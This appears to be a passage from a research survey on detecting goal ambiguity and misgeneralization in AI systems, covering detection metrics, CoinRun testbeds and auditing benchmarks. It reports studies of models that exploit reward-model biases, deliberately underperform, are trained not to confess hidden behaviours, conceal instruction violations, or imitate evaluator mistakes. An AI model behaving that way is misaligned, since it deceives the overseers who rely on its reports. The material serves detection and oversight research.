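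Even a perfect report of this kind would not show awareness of ambiguity. Suppose noise and price, measured on the same scale, had always been equal in the training examples. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are their values and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their weights, their contribution to a character's choice would be

$$p_1x_1 + p_2x_2 = (p_1+p_2)\,x_1$$

Training could then determine the sum of the weights but not how to divide it between noise and price. If the sum were 0.6, a model could put all of it on noise, all of it on price, or 0.3 on each. If a model relied only on noise and reported this, its report would describe its behaviour accurately but omit that price fitted the examples just as well.

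Researchers can train models to report their own behaviour more accurately, though the underlying goal remains hard to recover. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model to have known behaviours. They then trained a single adapter, an add-on that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. In one family of models, copies without the adapter described their behaviour correctly less than 10% of the time. With it, the rate was 37.7% for the smallest model and 77.3% for the largest.

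On a model trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, which scores answers during training, the adapter revealed 16 of 52 such behaviours. The model's responses never mentioned the goal behind them, which was to get high scores. Shenoy and colleagues also found that the adapter produced false reports. With the adapter, 33.0% of responses from two models that deliberately underperformed admitted to something like this behaviour, but so did 15.8% of responses from models that did not deliberately underperform.

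Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that introspection adapters missed some implanted behaviours entirely and consistently reported wrong ones instead. Their adapter, which also uses the model's fine-tuning data, detected all seven behaviours they tested and roughly halved the rate of false reports. Access to the data could be especially useful for detecting ambiguity, because the examples show whether two goals ever required different behaviour.

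### A response channel for these testbeds

The maths and Dispatch tests gave models no recognised way to say that training had left the goal unclear. The maths models had to choose one of four letters. In most of the Dispatch experiments, the models had to reply with a single line naming a crew, and any other reply would count as unreadable. Unreadable replies aren't a useful measure of doubt, because they were most common among fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air models, at 38%, when the documents and the 2% of clear examples all favoured profit.

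Adding an "unclear" option only at test time wouldn't be enough. After thousands of examples that always name a crew, a model might name one out of habit even if it could have described the ambiguity. Asking for a separate report after the answer would partly avoid this problem. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write such reports. In each report, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, states whether the answer followed them, and notes any uncertainties or ambiguities. The reward for the report depends only on the report's honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the main answer.

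In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke instructions without admitting it in 4.4% of cases on average. OpenAI attributes most of these cases to genuine confusion, including confusion over ambiguous instructions, so the method may be least reliable when instructions are ambiguous, which is when an ambiguity detector is most needed. Each report also covers only the instructions for one answer, while a Dispatch report would have to cover training as well. For example, it could state that the charter and profit favour different crews here but always favoured the same crew in the training examples.

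If researchers trained a model to write these reports by rewarding it for flagging every Dispatch case in which the charter and profit conflict, it could learn to spot that conflict without retaining any information about what its training had settled. They could instead adapt the method from Shenoy and colleagues by training an adapter on many models, each fine-tuned on data that fit either one goal or two. The correct report would then depend on the model's training as well as on the question.

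Dispatch already has the models needed to test such an adapter. Baines and colleagues trained one version of GLM-4.5-Air only on ambiguous examples and another on examples in which the charter always overrode profit. If both received the same assignment, one in which the charter and profit conflicted, only the first should report that its training had left the choice open. The assignment's wording couldn't explain a difference between their reports, but novelty could, since only the second model would have seen such conflicts in training.

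## Scoring detection: controls, false alarms and base rates

If a model reports that training left its goal open, the report counts as detection only if the model doesn't also report this when training settled the goal. That is why the Dispatch comparison needs two models. An agent's request for help or a monitor's flag needs the same check, so any detection score has to include cases where the goal is clear.

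### Hits, misses and false alarms

Most detectors give each case a score, such as the disagreement between two heads or an agent's uncertainty about its next move. The designer picks a threshold, and the detector flags every case that scores above it. Flagging an ambiguous case is a hit, and failing to flag one is a miss. The hit rate is the share of ambiguous cases the detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of clear cases it flags.

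A hit rate is uninformative without a false alarm rate, because a system that always asks scores 100% on both. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) report a similar case in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. They had a language model judge whether agents had failed at customer-service tasks, and it called 99% of the runs failures. Because 596 of the 660 runs had failed, about 90% of these failure verdicts would have been correct even if the judge had assigned them at random. Its confidence scores were no better than chance at separating failed runs from successful ones.

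Lowering the threshold never reduces the hit rate or the false alarm rate. Plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it (the AUC) is the probability that a random ambiguous case scores higher than a random clear one. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) makes small changes to a question and checks whether a model's answers become less stable. This method reached an AUC of up to 0.79 on questions about images. But an AUC covers every threshold, including impractical ones that flag half of all clear cases.

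A threshold that suits one model can be useless for another. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, agents rated how incomplete a household task was, from 0 to 1, and had to ask if the rating reached the threshold. About half the tasks lacked an object or a destination. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply these rates, in per cent:

| Threshold | GPT-5.1: hits | GPT-5.1: false alarms | DeepSeek-v3.2-exp: hits | DeepSeek-v3.2-exp: false alarms |
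|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 62 | 5 | 98 | 73 |
| 0.50 | 48 | 3 | 93 | 66 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0 | 98 | 24 |

At a threshold of 0.75, GPT-5.1 almost stopped asking, while DeepSeek did better than at any lower threshold. The threshold was part of the prompt, so each setting needed new runs and the rows aren't points on a single curve. Each row is based on at most 100 tasks.

Several recent tests of clarifying questions report both missed ambiguities and false alarms. *When and What to Ask* (2026) reports the share of vague tasks on which a model asks and the share of clear tasks that it answers directly. On the same set of tasks, the agent trained in *CLEAT* (2026) asked questions on 85.6% of the vague ones and made the right decision on 83.95% of all tasks. Other methods that asked at equal rates on vague tasks often differed substantially in overall accuracy. In *When and How Should an Agent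 Clarify?* (2026), one standard agent asked more often about clear queries than about ambiguous ones, so its questions were a worse signal of ambiguity than random guessing.

HiL-Bench penalises excessive questions in a different way. Trinh and colleagues combine the share of gaps an agent asks about (recall) with the share of its questions that address a real gap (precision):

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

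On HiL-Bench, an agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so it scores 14.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 57.5% on the database tasks and GPT-5.4 scored 32.1%. But every task contains gaps, so the score doesn't measure how often an agent would interrupt someone whose request was complete.

### Declining to answer

Research on selective prediction, in which a model can decline to answer, uses a related pair of measures. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) defines coverage as the share of cases the model answers and selective risk as its error rate on those cases. A model can often lower its risk by answering less, so *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares methods at the same coverage.

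Low selective risk is not evidence of ambiguity detection. The outline classifier's confident "cow" for the animal on the dune would count as a success, and flagging the picture would count as lost coverage. *CHASE* (2026) avoids this problem by using simulated sequences whose ambiguity the designers know, so it can also measure whether the model declines on the ambiguous ones.

### Four kinds of level

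A detector can have many hits and few false alarms even if it responds only to novelty. A designer can check for this by testing all four combinations of familiar or new inputs with clear or ambiguous goals.

In CoinRun, this means using familiar and new backgrounds, each with the coin either at the right-hand wall or off the agent's usual route. When the coin is at the wall, the same route satisfies both goals, so the agent has nothing to ask. The table gives the percentage of levels that three idealised detectors would flag. The novelty detector responds to the overall look of the screen, and its threshold is set to flag 5% of ordinary levels.

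| Background | Coin | Goal | Always asks | Novelty detector | Ambiguity detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | At the wall | Clear | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Familiar | Moved | Ambiguous | 100 | 5 | 90 |
| New | At the wall | Clear | 100 | 100 | 5 |
| New | Moved | Ambiguous | 100 | 100 | 90 |

If the designer compared ordinary levels only with levels that had both a new background and a moved coin, the novelty detector would appear to have a 100% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate. Over all four kinds of level, both rates are 52.5%, which is no better than chance. The problem is clearest in levels with a new background and the coin at the wall.

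If every training coin stood beside the wall, however, a moved coin is new, and a more sensitive novelty detector could flag it without detecting any conflict between goals. One control would be to put another object of the same size, such as a crate, where it never appeared in training. Another would be to expose the detector to moved coins in levels without rewards. Moved coins would then be familiar, but the agent would still have no evidence about which goal was right.

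### Published controls

The closest published match to this design uses images. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, created digits that could be read in two ways, such as a shape between a 3 and an 8, and included some in the training data so that they weren't novel. They measured how well 16 detectors separated ordinary digits from ambiguous ones, and from unfamiliar images such as pictures of clothing. A detector based on the entropy of the network's output had an AUC of 0.97 for the ambiguous digits and 0.79 for the clothing. MDSA, a novelty detector that measures how far the network's activations are from those in training, had an AUC of 0.98 for the clothing but 0.31 for the ambiguous digits, which means it tended to rate them as more typical than the ordinary ones.

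That is strong evidence that novelty detection and ambiguity detection can succeed or fail independently, but the ambiguity was in the images rather than in the objective. The networks had also trained on ambiguous digits, so they could have learned to assign low confidence to them. CoinRun agents get no such training, and entropy was one of the signals that mostly triggered requests at the far wall. Weiss and colleagues also didn't test images that were both unfamiliar and ambiguous.

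*Reading the Room* (Aadithiyan, 2026) found a similar split in a small network that predicts what will happen next in a simulated control task. A probe on the network's internal state had an AUC of 0.72 for confusion, meaning a recent run of prediction errors, and 0.49 for novelty. Disagreement among five separately trained networks had an AUC of 0.55 for confusion and 0.97 for novelty. The result didn't hold on every task, and on a pendulum task the probe's AUC for confusion fell to 0.32–0.40. This kind of confusion also differs from goal ambiguity, since a network could predict every frame of CoinRun correctly without any information about whether the goal is the coin or the wall.

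Among the studies of goal misgeneralization, Abdel Sadek and colleagues include part of the control. They report scores on levels that don't distinguish the two goals and measure how well agents achieve the proxy. This separates agents with the wrong goal from agents that are bad at the game, but the agents can't flag anything. None of the CoinRun experiments described earlier checked for false alarms by testing a new background with the coin at the wall. The clarification tests include clear requests but don't vary how familiar the requests are.

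### Base rates

Even a detector that passes all four tests can produce mostly false alarms if ambiguous cases are rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of cases that are ambiguous, $h$ the hit rate and $f$ the false alarm rate. The precision, or share of flags that are right, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose a detector flags 90% of ambiguous cases (hits) and 5% of clear ones (false alarms). If half the cases are ambiguous, about 95% of its flags are correct. If one case in 1,000 is ambiguous, 100,000 cases include 100 ambiguous ones, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clear cases, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct.

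Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured how precision, the share of detections that are correct, changes with the base rate. Their detector scanned financial prices for sudden moves caused by official announcements. Its precision was 100% on a set of dates that all had announcements, 91% on a set where 82% did, and 18% on a set where about 10% did. Someone who had checked the detector only on the first two sets would have expected about 95% on the third. When nearly every test case is positive, there are too few negative cases to measure the false alarm rate.

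Half the test pictures in HappyFaces are in conflict, so precision measured there would be far higher than in ordinary use. Designers can correct for this by calculating precision for a stated base rate, as *PreAct-Bench* (2026) does for monitors that predict harmful behaviour. Measuring a very low false alarm rate is harder. If one case in 1,000 is ambiguous, the detector above would need a false alarm rate of about 0.09% for half its flags to be right. A designer would have to run about 3,300 clear cases without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate was that low.

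### What a question costs

Low precision can be acceptable if errors are expensive. Suppose a question costs $c$, an error costs $L$, and an answer always prevents the error. If $p$ is the probability that acting without asking would be an error, the agent should ask when

$$pL > c, \quad \text{or} \quad p > c/L$$

If a question takes one minute of someone's time and an error takes 50 minutes to fix, the agent should ask whenever the chance of an error is above 2%. If the error takes five minutes to fix, the threshold is 20%. This old result is known as Chow's rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the equivalent example for a classifier: if declining to answer is 0.2 times as bad as an error, it should answer only when its best label has a probability above 0.8.

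The same reasoning shows when the detector from the base-rate example is worth using. Assume the agent always makes an error on an ambiguous case unless it asks. About one flag in 57 prevents an error, so using the detector is better than never asking if an error is more than 57 times as bad as a question. The detector also misses one ambiguous case in every 10,000 cases. If an error is more than about 9,500 times as bad as a question, asking every time is better than relying on the detector.

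A fixed threshold is therefore wrong for some tasks whenever the stakes vary. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had agents estimate how much the answer to a question would improve their final choice, and ask only if the improvement outweighed the burden of asking. This matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses the same principle. But the estimate depends on the agent's beliefs about what the user might want. A CoinRun agent that assigned zero probability to "get the coin" as the goal would expect to gain nothing by asking about it, no matter how serious a mistake would be.

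### Timing

Flagging an ambiguity is less useful after the agent has made the mistake. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave agents missing information at set points in a task, whether or not the agents had asked for it. On tool-use tasks with part of the goal missing, the success rate (at least one success in three attempts) was 0.40 without the information. It was 0.78 when the information arrived 10% of the way through and 0.50 at 30%, but by 70% there was no benefit. Information about which data to use stayed useful for longer.

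Agents on their own tended to ask questions too late. In 300 sessions on workplace tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52%, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

A CoinRun test could count a flag as a hit only if it comes before the agent passes the coin. Many of the requests at the far wall in Trinh and colleagues' experiments would then count as misses. The designer should also give the detector the same number of steps on clear and ambiguous levels. A detector with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm at each step has a 99.4% chance of at least one in 100 steps. An agent that misses the coin may stay at the wall until time runs out, and those extra steps alone would produce more flags on the ambiguous levels.

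Run length has distorted results elsewhere. In one test in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, the number of steps alone predicted GPT-5.1's failures with an AUC of 0.96–0.99, which matched or beat the corresponding scores based on the agent's stated confidence.

### Training seeds

Hit rates may also vary between training seeds, as the maze agents' choices did. An average hit rate of 90% across ten agents could mean that each catches 90% of ambiguous cases, or that nine catch all of them and one catches none. A designer should therefore train several agents and report each one's hit and false alarm rates.

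The variation in a detector's AUC between training runs differs a lot from one experiment to another. Weiss and colleagues trained each network five times, and the standard deviation of a detector's AUC averaged only 0.015, with a maximum of 0.124. In the control task that Aadithiyan studied, the standard deviation over five seeds was 0.074 and the mean AUC was 0.715.

### Who sets the threshold, and on what data

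The person who sets the threshold decides how to trade interruptions against errors, and different people may bear the consequences. The data used to set the threshold also matters. Trinh and colleagues used only ordinary levels to set their CoinRun thresholds, while Naagarajan and Streif used only successful runs and chose a threshold that flags 10% of them. Both methods are realistic because neither needs examples of the problem it is meant to detect. But if 1% of runs fail, only about 9% of the runs flagged at that 10% threshold will be failures, even if the monitor catches every failure. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using their monitor to rank runs for human review.

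A threshold can also fix how often the system declines. *CHASE* sets the threshold on validation data so that the model answers 80% or 90% of cases. If only one case in 1,000 were ambiguous, a model that answered 90% would decline 100 cases in 1,000, and at least 99 of those would be clear.

A threshold chosen to meet a target error rate may miss it on new data. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) measures the gap between the target error rate and the rate achieved in testing. For a goal-ambiguity detector, the equivalent check would be to set the threshold on ordinary CoinRun levels, then measure false alarms on levels with new backgrounds and the coin at the wall.

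The designer should not choose the threshold using levels with moved coins. Doing so could make the result look better, but it would use knowledge of the ambiguity the detector is supposed to find. If the designer adjusts the threshold using some of the new-background levels, they should measure the final false alarm rate on backgrounds not used for the adjustment.

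## What a pass says about ambiguities nobody built in

A detector is most useful for ambiguities nobody has thought of, because anyone who knows about an ambiguity in the training data can often fix it by adding examples that settle the goal. But a designer can't deliberately put an ambiguity they haven't thought of in a test. A detector might flag nearly every moved coin in CoinRun, on any background, with few false alarms, but the designer moved those coins because they already suspected that an agent might run for the wall. In the yellow-gem maze, the designers planned a choice between colour and shape, and only later work showed that the agents had faced a choice between colour channels.

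### Three hundred levels, one ambiguity

Suppose a detector flags the ambiguity in all 300 distinguishing levels of a CoinRun test. If its true miss rate is $p$ and the levels are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is $(1-p)^{300}$. That chance is 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

The designer can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%, because a detector with a higher rate would have had a more than 95% chance of missing at least one level.

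This bound holds only for levels from the generator that made those 300. The generator varied the platforms, saws and monsters, but the ambiguity in every level was whether the goal was the coin or the wall, so the designer tested one ambiguity 300 times. A detector with a hand-written rule to flag any coin that isn't beside a wall would also pass, but it couldn't detect any other ambiguity.

For a claim about ambiguities in general, the thing to count is the pair of goals. Call all the levels that share a pair a family. If a detector passes on $k$ independently chosen families, the same calculation bounds the share of families on which it would fail:

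| Families tested, all passed | Upper bound on the share it would fail (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

If results within a family are only partly alike, extra levels add some information. With $n$ levels in families of $m$, and a correlation $\rho$ between results in the same family, the test is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

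independent levels. For 300 levels in ten families of 30, that is 300 if $\rho$ is 0, about 19 if it is 0.5 and 10 if it is 1.

Even the bounds in the table assume that the families are a random sample of the ambiguities the system will meet, and nobody has a list of those to sample from. Designers choose pairs they can name and build, so 59 passes would mostly bound the failure rate on ambiguities that designers find easy to think of.

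### When the evaluator can't check the answer

Some ambiguities are hard to test even after someone has thought of them. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to say whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every training label is right, the agent could be learning to report either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. These goals differ only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to find, which the engineer can't label reliably.

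Friedl and colleagues make this precise with causal influence diagrams, which show how facts, decisions and rewards affect one another. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of training distributions, $U$ the training objective and $\tilde{U}$ a rival objective. Training has goal-environment ambiguity if the same policies are best under both objectives on every training distribution:

$$\arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[U] = \arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[\tilde{U}] \quad \text{for all } \sigma \in \mathcal{S}$$

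This condition must hold exactly. If one training level in 1,000 has its coin away from the agent's route, the best policies differ and the definition no longer applies. The gridworld experiments with rare distinguishing levels showed that agents can still learn the proxy in that case.

Their definition of goal misgeneralization requires the agent to act optimally for $U$ on every training distribution. On the new distributions, the agent must act optimally for some other objective $\tilde{U}$ and fall far short of the best possible result under $U$. No real CoinRun agent plays perfectly, but the second requirement excludes agents that fail only because they lack capability.

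The main theorem concerns an evaluator that rewards answers matching its own best guess. Suppose the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong on some other distribution. Then a training strategy that doesn't distinguish between agents that perform optimally in training may produce one that imitates the evaluator, instead of an honest one that reports what it considers most likely.

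The proof uses an agent that always gives the evaluator's answer. The evaluator is always right in training, so the agent's answers are correct and earn full reward, and training does not select against it. Outside training, the agent repeats the evaluator's mistakes. Friedl and colleagues first prove a general version for any ambiguous training environment and any rival objective that diverges badly enough elsewhere.

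They also prove a stronger result for an evaluator that makes predictable mistakes during training. In that case every optimal agent imitates the evaluator, because copying the mistakes earns more reward than being honest. This result needs conditions that the main theorem doesn't, including that the agent's answer affects nothing except its reward.

The main theorem depends mostly on indifference, the assumption that, for all the developers know, the training algorithm might return either agent. Given that assumption, the conclusion is not very surprising. Real training algorithms have biases, such as the bias toward easily learned features that makes ordinary ensembles agree, and a bias could make the imitator much more or much less likely. The theorem shows that a bad outcome is possible, but not whether its probability is one in a million or 99%. Friedl and colleagues also assume that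 the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so that each question has a clear meaning for both.

The theorem's reasoning extends to a detector that learns from a designer's labels, although the theorem itself isn't about detectors. Suppose the designer correctly labels every case in a testbed as ambiguous or clear, but would label a case clear if they hadn't noticed its ambiguity. The rules "flag what is ambiguous" and "flag what the designer would call ambiguous" then earn the same reward in training. If training favors neither rule, it may produce a detector that follows the second, and testing on more of the designer's own levels wouldn't reveal the problem.

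It may still be possible to detect an unplanned ambiguity. The theorem covers training that depends only on an agent's behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which examine a network's internals, to provide feedback. A method such as DivDis doesn't learn from a designer's flags, but it needs unlabelled data in which the two features predict different labels.

### Benchmarks that disagree

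Researchers can measure whether success on one planted shortcut predicts success on another. The best evidence concerns accuracy on datasets like Waterbirds in their original form, where the training data includes some exceptions to the shortcut. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published scores for 22 training methods. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark, and scores on the two were negatively correlated. Even scores on Waterbirds and CelebA, the two most popular benchmarks of this kind, agreed only mildly.

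Some of these benchmarks may not be measuring reliance on shortcuts at all, so Bell and colleagues proposed three requirements. Under "ERM failure" (ERM is ordinary training), a benchmark must make an ordinarily trained network do much worse on some groups than on others. Under "discriminative power", it must give different methods different scores. Under "convergent validity", it must agree most with benchmarks that pose a similar problem. They measured how similar two problems are with

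$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{worst-group labels} \mid \text{reweighted network})}{P(\text{worst-group labels} \mid \text{ordinary network})}$$

The reweighted network is trained with more weight on small groups, which discourages it from using the shortcut. A high $K$ means the shortcut causes much of the difficulty. $K$ was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.47 for NICO++, so doing badly on NICO++ may have little to do with shortcuts.

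ImageNetBG, which tests reliance on backgrounds, met none of the requirements. An ordinary network's accuracy on it varied between groups with a standard deviation of only 0.65 points, compared with 12.65 on Waterbirds. The ordinary version of MultiNLI lacked convergent validity. That result may not apply to MultiNLI-CC, because $K$ rose on Waterbirds and CelebA when the researchers strengthened the correlation.

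They also built Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds. It had the same $K$ and convergent validity score as Waterbirds. Passing both would give a designer little more evidence about how a method handles unfamiliar shortcuts than passing one.

Bell and colleagues recommend that someone with a new dataset use the method that did best on the benchmark whose $K$ is closest to the new dataset's. In their test, this approach gave the best or joint-best accuracy on five of eight datasets. But its largest lead over the next-best way of choosing was 1.11 points, and on one dataset it did 7.69 points worse than a method chosen by average score. Calculating $K$ also requires group labels, so someone must already know what the shortcut is. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) found that other methods, which penalise reliance on shortcuts,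 can leave the problem unsolved, particularly when nobody knows the shortcut in advance.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) offers an explanation for the disagreement. In Waterbirds and CelebA, the shortcut is a simple signal that changes a lot between settings, which favours methods that use group labels. When the changes are subtle and spread over many features, the conditions that make those methods work may not hold.

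Other follow-up work found that many benchmarks don't penalise shortcuts. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derived conditions under which new data will reveal that a model relies on a shortcut. They audited leading datasets and found that on most of them, models that did better on familiar data also did better on new data. A model could pass such a test while relying heavily on a shortcut that still works on the new data. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) summarises the paper's advice, which includes not averaging results across datasets.

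Averaging within a dataset can also hide failures. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced OODSelect, which searches existing test sets for groups of examples on which better models do worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set. According to MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the researchers trained thousands of models and found the examples that the most accurate ones got wrong. They separated out examples that were simply hard to classify.

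Nobody planted these failures, and deliberately built datasets may contain similar surprises. *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* shows that the group labels in standard benchmarks don't capture all the spurious correlations in them. A designer relying on those labels could therefore count a correct flag as a false alarm, as with the colour channels.

### What planted ambiguities are good for

Despite these limits, planted ambiguities have a big advantage because the designer knows which cases are ambiguous and can count the misses. In ordinary data, nobody knows how many ambiguities there are or what share of them a detector found. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) makes the same case for trojans, which are hidden triggers that researchers plant in a network to make it give a chosen wrong answer. Looking for a planted trigger resembles looking for an unknown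 bug, but researchers can compare tools against a known answer.

Small testbeds also make repetition cheap, which is how researchers found the one unusual maze agent among 512.

A single failure can refute a general claim that no number of passes could prove. CoinRun was enough to show that low confidence in the next move isn't a general sign of a mistaken goal. Raji, Bender and colleagues criticise treating a few influential benchmarks as measures of general ability, but their criticism applies much more to passes than to failures. The test does have to be fair, and it isn't if the agent's network can't detect one of the two features.

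Planted shortcuts have already been used this way to test explanation methods, which are supposed to reveal what a model relies on. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models that verifiably relied on a planted signal, then tested three types of explanation, including maps of the parts of an input that influence the answer. The explanations were ineffective at detecting this reliance when the user didn't already know what the signal was, especially if it was hard to see, like a blurred background. The maps could also indicate reliance on a signal that the model didn't use.

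*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about some explanation methods by comparing their output for models trained with and without the planted signal. The two papers disagree about particular methods and how to score them, and researchers can investigate the disagreement only because they know which models rely on the signal.

### Hidden pairs and a second team

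A pass is more informative if the people who build the detector don't know the pair of features. In the CoinRun and HappyFaces experiments, the researchers testing a method knew the pair in advance and could have tuned the method to it without meaning to.

*The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) describes a contest in which the organisers planted 16 trojans in an image network, disclosed 12 and asked entrants to find the other four by any means. The four secret triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. The spoon was meant to make the network answer "lawn mower". Entrants did know that the triggers were natural objects, so they knew what kind of thing to look for.

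In a similar contest for goal ambiguity, one team would choose the features and build the training data, and another would build the detector. The first team should also supply some datasets in which the goal is clear.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a larger test of this kind on language models. They trained each of 14 hidden behaviours into models in four ways, making 56 models. They taught the behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used one of two methods, one more effective than the other, to train the model not to confess. An investigator agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour.

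With ordinary chat alone, the investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had the model continue many different pieces of text, raised this to 58.0%. With that tool, the rate reached 86.6% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. The tool's benefit largely disappeared on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training.

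Results also varied between behaviours. With summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool, the investigator identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. For a behaviour concerning animal welfare, the summaries reduced the number from 60 to 37. Someone who tested Petri on only one of these behaviours would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

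AuditBench doesn't test goal ambiguity, because its models learned the behaviour from clear demonstrations or descriptions. Every model also had a hidden behaviour, so the score doesn't measure false alarms. But if success depends this much on how researchers instilled a behaviour, an ambiguity detector that passes on one kind of training may well fail on another.

### Many families, with some held out

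Another approach is to build many families and test the detector only on those its developers didn't use. *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, an account of a project run partly with an automated research system from Redwood Research, does something close to this with text. In one example, the training passages were Spanish code and English prose, so a model could sort them by language or by whether they contained code. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, the model sorted by language.

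The project used 37 features, including lying, emotional tone and writing in capitals. It built 663 pairs of features and trained on both possible combinations of each pair, for a total of 1,326 contests. It gave each feature a strength rating, as in Brown and Young's maze study. When one pair was left out of the fitting, the ratings correctly predicted which of its features would win in 92.4% of cases for fine-tuned models and 96.5% for probes.

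This shows that a result can carry over to a new pair of features, but each feature in that pair had already appeared in dozens of others. The ratings also predict only which feature a model will follow, not whether anything will detect the ambiguity. When two features were about equally strong, where one might hope for doubt, about 40% of the fine-tuning runs produced a model that confidently gave nearly every passage the same label.

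Features related to safety, such as lying and sycophancy, were among the weakest. If a monitor's training examples of lying also shared a more obvious feature, the monitor would probably learn the obvious one. A detector that had passed only on conspicuous pairs, such as a coin and a wall, might miss that ambiguity. The write-up reports about an 80% chance that its overall story is right and a better-than-even chance that at least one of its conclusions is wrong.

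For a stricter test of detection, developers could use the same materials to tune a detector on pairs made from 30 of the features, then test it on the 21 possible pairs of the remaining seven. Each pair would also need a version with a clear goal, trained on all four combinations. All four are needed because adding only Spanish prose to the example above would rule out sorting by language, but "Spanish and code" would still fit as well as "code". If the detector passed on all 21 pairs, the earlier formula would put its failure rate at 13% or less, but that bound is too optimistic because the pairs share seven features and so aren't independent.

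Researchers can also use planted cases to check a search before using it to look for unplanned ones. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model repeatedly propose and refine descriptions of what a reward model might wrongly favour. The search recovered known biases and found new ones, such as the reward model Skywork-V2-8B often preferring answers with redundant spacing or made-up content.

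A search for goal ambiguities could give a rough estimate of how many remain. If it found eight of ten planted ambiguities and four unplanned ones, its success rate on the planted ones would be 80%. This suggests there are about $4/0.8 = 5$ unplanned ambiguities in total, so one is still to be found. The estimate assumes that unplanned ambiguities are as easy to find as planted ones. They are probably harder to find, because people can plant only the ambiguities they have already thought of, so the true number is likely to be higher.

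## Whether results carry over to capable models

Many experiments with deliberately ambiguous goals used small systems, such as game agents trained on a single game. A current frontier model has learned from an enormous amount of text, so it can explain what coins in platform games are for and may have read about CoinRun. These differences don't all change the detection rate in the same direction.

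To flag an ambiguity, a system has to encode the difference between two goals, treat the choice between them as unsettled, and signal this. Let $r$ be the share of ambiguous cases in which it encodes the difference, $u$ the share of those in which it treats the goal as unsettled, and $s$ the share of those in which it gives a signal. Leaving aside lucky flags, the hit rate is

$$h = r \times u \times s$$

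Suppose a small agent has $r = 0.30$ and $u = s = 0.90$, so its hit rate is 24%. A large model with $r = 0.95$, $u = 0.30$ and $s = 0.90$ has a hit rate of 26%. The scores are similar, but the small agent usually can't distinguish the goals, while the large model nearly always can and is usually confident about which one is right.

### What the system encodes

Trinh and colleagues suspect that their CoinRun agent never encoded the coin. If so, it couldn't have flagged the coin as a possible goal. Pretraining removes much of this limit. On Waterbirds-CC, for example, DivDis worked far better with a pretrained ResNet than with one trained from scratch. A low detection rate in a CoinRun agent is therefore weak evidence that a frontier model would also miss the ambiguity.

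Richer representation can also produce more false alarms. If a model encodes 100 features that all accompanied the label in training, and each independently departs from it on 1% of new inputs, then at least one departs from it on $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, of new inputs. Most of these features would be implausible goals. If every cow in the training set faced left, hardly anyone would want a classifier to ask about a cow facing right. A capable model therefore has to judge which rival goals are plausible, a problem that barely arises for an agent that encodes only a few features.

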